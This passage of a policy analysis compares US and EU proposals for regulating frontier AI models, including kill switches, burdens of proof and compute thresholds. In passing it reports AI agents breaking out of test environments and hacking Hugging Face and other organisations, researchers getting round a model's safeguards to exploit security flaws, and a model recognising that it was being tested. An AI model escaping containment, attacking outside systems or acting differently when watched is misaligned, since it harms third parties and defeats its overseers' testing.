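Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced a narrower bill on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. It would require a "kill switch" for the most powerful models and let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down or limit a model in certain emergencies, including a loss of control. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports a maximum penalty of $20 million a day for defying an order. Because the government would act in response to an emergency, the developer would not have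 to prove beforehand that a model is safe.

In September, Senate negotiators John Thune and Ted Cruz, both Republicans, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, were drafting a bill that would give the government much broader power. They had not published a text. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters report that the bill would give developers a duty of care to prevent catastrophic risks and let the government block the release of models it judged unsafe. Companies could challenge such a decision in federal court.

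How much the right to sue would help a company depends on how the bill sets up the court case. When a company challenges a federal agency, American courts usually ask whether the agency considered the evidence and explained itself reasonably. If the Senate kept that standard, the company could have the better evidence and still lose. If the bill instead required the government to ask a judge for an order, the government would have to persuade the judge. The model would presumably stay off the market during a challenge under the first version and could stay on it under the second, unless the judge granted a temporary order.

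The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, goes furthest. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with at least one trait from a list of "precursor" traits. On that description, a listed trait works like a conclusive presumption, because a developer couldn't avoid the ban by showing that its system was safe. The bill's reach therefore depends on which traits are listed. *Reason* magazine's *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) argues that the bill covers systems people already use.

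| Proposal | Trigger | What someone must show | Who decides | Developer's chance to contest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Policy model law, 2024 | A powerful general-purpose system | Developer must justify a permit | New federal agency | Permit application, plus a fast track for narrow tools |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill, 2025 | More than 10^26 operations | Developer must supply information and submit to tests, but needn't pass them | Department of Energy | No finding of danger to contest |
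| FRONTIER Act, 2026 | More than 10^26 operations, adjustable by rule | Developer must publish and follow a framework | Commerce Department, with licensed verifiers for the largest developers | Can comment on changes to the rule |
| Lieu–Moran bill, 2026 | An emergency such as loss of control | Government must identify the emergency | Department of Homeland Security | Not settled in the published account |
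| Senate draft, 2026 | The most advanced capabilities | Government must judge the model unsafe, by an unknown standard | Federal government | Challenge in federal court |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, 2026 | Superintelligence or a "precursor" trait | Only that the system has the trait | Not settled in the published account | Can deny the trait, but safety is no answer |

None of the six creates a true rebuttable presumption like the EU's, which has a numerical trigger and a procedure for rebuttal. The permit law comes closest in effect, but it puts the burden of proof on the developer from the start.

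### The federal government's practice in 2026

While Congress was drafting legislation, the executive branch discussed putting a burden on developers but did not define it. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model after the model autonomously found thousands of software vulnerabilities. According to CSIS, Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, then said that the White House was considering a process for releasing models "after they've been proven safe". Taken literally, that would have put the whole burden of persuasion on developers.

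According to the Hoover Institution, the executive order that President Trump signed in early June set up a voluntary framework for companies to give federal evaluators access to models before release, and expressly ruled out any reading that would authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance.

On 12 June, days after the order, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said the department acted after the government learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that let them use the model to find and exploit security flaws. The controls applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models for everyone. Lawfare describes this as the first time the United States had applied export controls to an AI model rather than to chips. Roll Call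 reports that the department lifted the controls later in June.

The episode had most of the effects of a presumption of danger but few of its protections. A single report about one model's safeguards was enough to start it. The department hadn't published a threshold to warn Anthropic in advance, or a standard of proof the company had to meet to have the restriction lifted. The full restriction applied while the government decided. A provider contesting the EU's presumption knows which threshold put it in the class and where to send its arguments, and it can keep selling its model while it waits.

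The best defence of the department's action is that it needed to act quickly. If officials had good reason to think that anyone could use the model to break into computer systems, a procedure with notices and draft decisions would have been too slow. The controls also lasted only weeks. These points support an emergency power like the one in the Lieu–Moran bill, but they don't explain why the standard had to be unwritten.

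### Who should have to go first

People who want developers to prove safety first can start from the size of the possible harm. Suppose that wrongly delaying a safe model costs $1 billion and wrongly releasing a dangerous one costs $100 billion. If p is the probability that the model is dangerous, delay is the cheaper choice whenever:

p × 100 > (1 − p) × 1

That is true for any p above about 1 percent. If a government had to show that danger was more likely than not, it would have to allow many releases whose expected loss far exceeded the loss from waiting.

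The developer also holds most of the evidence. Yoshua Bengio, who helped lead the drafting of the EU's Code of Practice, says companies shouldn't "grade their own homework". A requirement to persuade an outsider would prevent that. In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, Americans for Responsible Innovation accepts that private assessors might eventually do most of the assessment work, but only if the government approves them and keeps the authority to act when they fail.

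The case for making the government prove danger first starts from the same calculation. If the limit is 1 percent, the developer has to show that it is 99 percent sure, and nobody has tests that good. Anthropic struggled in 2026 to rule out that its models could replace a junior researcher, even though it had full access to them and every reason to try. A duty to prove safety could therefore become a ban on frontier models, or a licence that officials grant to companies they trust. The June controls show why the second outcome is a concern, since Anthropic lost its newest products without a published test that it could have passed.

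A refusal in Washington also doesn't stop companies elsewhere from releasing similar models. The day after Anthropic withdrew its models, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 for anyone to download and advertised it as free from such restrictions, according to Lawfare. The $100 billion in the example is a benefit of delay only if delay prevents the harm, and it prevents much less when a rival offers a similar model to everyone.

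The worst incident of the summer gives little support to either side. In July, while OpenAI was measuring an unreleased model's hacking abilities, an agent built partly on that model broke out of its test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. A rule that developers must prove safety before release would have required that kind of test, but wouldn't by itself have made the test safe to run. A rule that requires the government to prove danger first would have applied only after the attack.

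A law could split the two duties by requiring the developer to produce thorough test results and give officials access, and requiring the government to justify blocking the model. The government would have a few weeks to do so, under a standard of proof well below "more likely than not". This would use the developer's better access to evidence without requiring it to prove that its model lacks dangerous capabilities. It would work only if officials could run or check the tests themselves, and Senate negotiators were still fighting over control of the tests in September.

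## The dispute over raising the EU threshold and the first months of enforcement

The European Commission can change the EU's compute threshold, whereas in California only the Legislature can change the state's. Article 51(3) of the AI Act requires the Commission to amend the 10^25 FLOP threshold by delegated act, and to add benchmarks and other indicators, when necessary to reflect the state of the art. Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, and either can extend that period by another three.

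If 30 models exceed the threshold but are nowhere near the frontier, each provider can try to persuade the Commission to accept a rebuttal, or the Commission can release them all by raising the threshold once through a delegated act. The second route is much less work, but it shifts the burden of persuasion to the Commission, which would have to designate any dangerous model between the old and new thresholds and justify doing so.

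Article 51(3) gives algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as examples of developments that could justify changing the threshold. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, while more efficient hardware is a reason to raise it, because it brings more ordinary models above the threshold.

### The campaign for 10^26

France and Germany pressed for a higher threshold in 2025 to reduce the burden on their own companies, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*. Yoshua Bengio and other experts also supported revising the threshold, together with a rebuttal mechanism. The Act already had such a mechanism, so they presumably wanted a more workable one. The Commission planned to brief national governments in September 2025 and preferred to keep the question separate from its wider effort to simplify EU digital law.

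*Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an industry position paper from 2025 in the German parliament's lobbying register, urged the Commission to raise the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, ideally before the duties began that August. It argued that the existing threshold covered models less capable than legislators had intended. It also proposed that the Commission stop counting the compute that developers use to generate synthetic data, which would have raised the effective threshold further.

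The Commission had expert advice to draw on. In *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*, Heim and Koessler (2024) recommended using compute only as a first filter to trigger notification and closer scrutiny. They also advised regulators to update thresholds and add other measures as the technology changed. The Commission's Joint Research Centre also published six reports on the capabilities, categorisation and risks of general-purpose models, according to MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation*.

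None of this produced a decision. The Commission's priorities for 2026 included procedural rules for general-purpose models and the AI Office's market surveillance role (MLex, *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*). In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission still hadn't committed to an update, although observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months. As of December 2026, the threshold is still 10^25, and no delegated act to change it is publicly known.

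The delay has had one benefit. The evidence for 10^26 looked fairly good in 2025 and looks much worse now.

### Too many models above the threshold

By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified more than 30 publicly announced models that it believed had taken more than 10^25 FLOP to train. In May 2026, CSIS counted only about 18, also using Epoch's estimates. The counts probably differ because some developers disclose nothing, so anyone counting their models has to decide how much guesswork to accept.

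The number will grow whichever count is right. Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* that 103 to 306 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. Epoch AI concludes from its own projections that a rule based on training compute must either handle many models or raise its threshold over time. It adds that its projections probably understate the total, because developers publish less about models well behind the frontier.

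The industry is right that many of these models can't be among the most advanced, which the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities requires. Meta's largest Llama 3 model, from 2024, was trained with nearly four times the threshold amount of compute and is now far behind the most advanced models.

But counting models exaggerates the burden. A few large companies trained most of them, and those companies owe the same duties for their newest models anyway. They can reuse much of the work, and the Code of Practice reduces their duties for models that are similarly safe or safer. Over-inclusion mainly hurts a company whose only model above the threshold is less capable than the leading models. That company has the best case for rebuttal, if it can get a quick decision.

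### Capable models with less compute

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, gave the strongest evidence of the opposite error. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Outside estimates of their training compute had generally been too high. Kaplan's explanation is that better algorithms have contributed more to recent progress than larger training runs.

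According to *backslashN's Shortform*, a forum thread started by backslashN (2026), Anthropic's Sam McCandlish clarified that the figure includes the training that follows the main run, so the company hasn't left out a large part of the total. But a commenter pointed out that the word "most" still allows for the biggest models, such as Mythos and Fable, to have used more.

It also provides little information about the present EU threshold. A model trained with 6 × 10^25 FLOP is below the American threshold but at six times the European one. Anthropic hasn't said that any of its 2026 models was trained with less than 10^25 FLOP.

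The figure does weaken the case for raising the EU threshold to 10^26. At that level, most of the year's Claude models would have triggered no presumption, and the Commission would have had to designate them individually under Annex XIII. It might not have known which ones to examine, because providers don't have to notify it of models below the threshold and outsiders had overestimated the compute.

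The problem may also get worse. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that Kaplan thinks a developer could in future stay at the frontier without any single training run above 10^26 FLOP, even with no limit on the pace of its research. Since June 2026, Anthropic has proposed that American laws lower their threshold to 10^25, the EU's figure. The European lobbying paper proposed raising the EU's threshold to the American figure.

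Anthropic has an interest here, though not an obvious one. A lower American threshold would impose duties on its own models as well as competitors'. The compute disclosure also made the company look efficient shortly before it sold shares to the public. Neither point gives much reason to doubt the figure, which embedded evaluators could check.

### Compute spent when a model runs

Training compute also leaves out the operations a model performs when people use it. A developer or customer can raise a model's ability without further training by letting it reason for longer, make many attempts at a problem and keep the best, or work through a long task with tools.

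Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training when the model answers in a single pass might take only 10^24 if the model uses more compute at run time. Measurements support the general point. In *More compute, more capability*, the UK's AI Security Institute found that standard limits on agents' compute had led testers to understate what models could do in cyberattacks.

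Ansari also cites a list of four ways a developer can reach frontier ability while staying below a training threshold: fine-tune a smaller model, reuse parts of existing ones, expand a model it already has, or use more compute at run time. The Commission's counting rules do not cover run-time compute, but they partly cover the other three methods, because a provider that builds on existing weights must count the compute that produced them.

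Run-time compute would be hard to include in the threshold. Training happens once and has a total, but run-time compute varies with each user and question. The same model might run for a few seconds on a recipe and a week on a software project, so a run-time threshold would classify uses of a model instead of the model itself. Ansari proposes separate rules for the run-time stage, with training thresholds kept as a first screen.

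### What sixfold efficiency gains imply

How fast does a fixed number go out of date? Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put many benchmarks on one scale and used it to compare models across several years. Their estimate is that developers need about six times less compute each year to reach the same ability. If that rate has held since the negotiators agreed on the threshold in December 2023, the ability that took 10^25 FLOP then now takes:

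10^25 / 6^3 = 10^25 / 216 ≈ 4.6 × 10^22 FLOP

That is less than half of 10^23, the figure the Commission uses as a rough sign that a model is general-purpose. A model that the guidelines would normally leave out of the regime could now match the ability that seemed to justify special duties in 2023.

The result depends heavily on the rate. Even at the slowest of these rates, threefold a year, the equivalent of the 2023 threshold would be 27 times lower after three years, at about 3.7 × 10^23. At tenfold a year, it would be 10^22. These rates are averages across benchmarks, and the compute needed for a particular dangerous skill may fall faster or more slowly.

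Whether the Commission should respond by lowering the threshold depends on the presumption's purpose. If the aim is to catch a fixed level of danger, such as real help with a biological weapon, the threshold ought to fall every year, because the skill stays just as dangerous when it takes less compute to produce. But if the Commission followed the sixfold estimate, it would have to presume high-impact capabilities in a great many small models, most of them harmless, and crossing the threshold would become very weak evidence of those capabilities.

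The Act takes the other approach and compares each model with the most advanced ones. On that reading, ability that was impressive in 2023 is no longer high-impact, and the threshold should rise with the frontier. Erben and colleagues reported that training compute for notable models grew four- to fivefold a year up to 2024. Had the Commission indexed the threshold to that trend, it would have multiplied the figure by between 64 and 125 over three years:

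4^3 × 10^25 = 6.4 × 10^26 FLOP

5^3 × 10^25 ≈ 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP

According to Kaplan's figures, both numbers are well above the training compute used for most of the 2026 Claude models, so an indexed threshold would have missed several models at or near the frontier.

A modest increase, to perhaps 2 or 3 × 10^25, might safely free some outdated models from the presumption. Nobody outside the companies has the data needed to choose the new figure, though the AI Office can request it. Until then, it is probably better to keep the current figure, handle outdated models through faster rebuttals, and look for a second trigger to cover efficient models that fall below the threshold.

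### Benchmarks as a trigger

Benchmarks measure ability more directly than compute does, and the Act's own test compares abilities. The industry paper called capability tests the best measure in principle, but proposed them as an optional alternative to compute because benchmarks soon stop being useful and lack a standard method.

If providers may choose between optional tests, they will choose whichever one exempts their model. A company with an efficient, highly capable model would choose compute, and one with a large, mediocre model would choose benchmarks. Benchmark results can still be useful as a rebuttal, because they let the provider of the large model show that it's mediocre without helping the provider of the efficient one.

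A benchmark trigger would need updating too, because a fixed score would soon cover every new model, just as a fixed amount of compute does. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, has risen about 90 percent faster since April 2024 than in the two years before, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*.

A relative rule would fit the Act better, but it would require choosing a model to compare others with. Suppose the Commission presumed high-impact capabilities in any model within 10 points of the best. According to 机器之心, Anthropic runs its own version of the Epoch index, on which its best released model, Fable 5.2, scores 179.4 and an unreleased model from November scores 186.3. If Fable 5.2 were the reference, the cut-off would be 169.4, and the older Fable 5 would just exceed it with 169.9. Using the unreleased model instead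 would raise the cut-off to 176.3, which would exclude Fable 5 and leave OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra above it by 0.1 points.

GPT-6.2 Astra's score also comes from its public configuration, while Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration. A tenth of a point is far too small to decide who has a legal duty when the configurations differ in this way. The regulator would have to set the same tools, number of attempts and compute budget for every test, and the AI Security Institute's results suggest that the compute budget alone could change who is covered.

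Providers can estimate compute before training, but they can only forecast a benchmark score at that stage. For these reasons, a benchmark trigger would work best as an addition to the compute threshold, to catch highly capable models that fall below it. Article 51(3) seems to allow this, since it lets the Commission supplement benchmarks and indicators as well as change the compute threshold.

### Pretraining loss as a trigger

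In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested another measure, pretraining loss, which is how badly a model predicts text after its main training run (lower is better). He proposed that AI companies adopt common limits based partly on loss, and that each company promise not to pass a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. His plan was voluntary, but a legislator could also use a loss value to trigger a presumption.

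Loss has real advantages. It sums up broad ability in one number and doesn't reach a ceiling as benchmarks do. A developer can measure it before reinforcement learning, the later stage that trains a model by rewarding successful answers. Kaplan agrees that it is an excellent research tool but objects to using it alone as a limit. His best evidence comes from OpenAI's own models, as Faisal (2026) summarises it in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*:

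| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models have almost the same loss but very different abilities, because o1 and o3 had much more reinforcement learning. A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but let through o3, which was more capable. In Kaplan's words, loss "tends to give a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound".

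That defect is less serious for a presumption than for a cap. A presumption's trigger only has to identify models that are probably capable. It can miss some capable models, provided that another mechanism can identify them. Still, the EU's compute count does better on this point because it includes reinforcement learning.

Kaplan's second objection is harder to answer. A developer can make its model's loss look worse at almost no commercial cost, for instance by changing how it ends the training run, because customers don't choose models by their loss. To make the model look worse on a capability index, the developer would have to sell a worse product or lie. Each company also measures loss on its own text and in its own units, so a regulator would have to supply a common set of texts and keep it secret from developers.

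He also worries that developers might avoid the trigger by taking a smaller pretrained model and training it more heavily with reinforcement learning, which can teach a model to chase scores. Anthropic put four models of different sizes through the same later training, and the larger ones behaved better in its automated tests. Misalignment scores, where lower is better, ranged from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan calls this result preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was also the most likely of the four to recognise that it was being tested.

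### Developer spending as a trigger

The cost of a single training run is little more than compute multiplied by a price. The drawback of a threshold based on that cost, as SB 1047 showed, is that the same sum buys more compute every year. According to the industry paper, investment in training is even less directly related to capability than data or compute.

A company's total spending on AI research is a more promising measure. Kaplan says compute remains "perhaps the most important resource" for that research, because developers use so much of it on experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. A company can shrink its final training run much more easily than its whole research programme, so a spending trigger would have a good chance of covering a developer that stays at the frontier with training runs below 10^26 FLOP.

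A presumption based on a company's spending would miss a small company that distils a competitor's model cheaply, and the Commission would struggle to audit a foreign developer's accounts. It also does not fit the present Act, which classifies models rather than companies. A rich company also makes many harmless models, so the presumption would need to be easy to rebut for each one. The EU would probably have to amend the Act to introduce such a rule, while a benchmark indicator would need only a delegated act.

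### Enforcement since 2 August 2026

The duties for systemic-risk models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents and information under Article 91, evaluate models and obtain access to them under Article 92, and require a provider to take corrective measures under Article 93 (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). Those measures can include restricting a model's availability or taking it off the market. The Commission can also fine providers for breaches, up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

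The unit responsible for this had 36 people when the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The AI Office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing, Mätzler reports. It also opened a complaint tool for the public, a separate channel for companies that build on other providers' models, and a secure route for whistleblowers. The whistleblower route may be the most useful for classification, because an employee is much more likely than an outsider to know that a company has understated its compute.

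Thirty-six people is a small staff for judging rebuttals on top of its other work. If only a third of the models in Kumar and Manning's lowest forecast led to a rebuttal, the Office would have more than 30 technical cases to decide by the end of 2028, each with a right to be heard and a reasoned decision. This workload is the best administrative argument for changing the threshold by delegated act. The argument is still hypothetical, because no rebuttal is publicly known.

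The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. They covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), on the Spanish blog TIC's en la Web, reports more than 30 recipients. Only providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions, so a provider could infer from its letter how the Office classified its models.

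A second round of questions followed in October, after agents being tested at OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other organisations' systems. The Office asked both companies for more details of the breaches and asked whether anyone in the EU had been affected. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or slip to January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A Commission spokesperson said only that officials were assessing the replies.

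As far as is publicly known, no one has disputed classification in any of these cases. The companies build some of the most capable models in the world and would have little to gain from denying it. The dispute is over whether the Act covers what they were doing. Lawyers contest the reach of its exemption for research activities, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents might still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Ansari also cites legal research that reads the exceptions for internal use narrowly.

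The law can presume that a model has high-impact capabilities long before anyone can buy it. But if the exemption for research testing applies, that presumption would bring no enforceable duties during the tests, which is when the agents broke out, and no change to the threshold could close this gap.

A dispute about classification is more likely to come from a company further behind, perhaps one that never notified the Commission and faces a fine. That company may have waited too long, because the ByteDance ruling suggests that a company can't present its rebuttal evidence for the first time in court.
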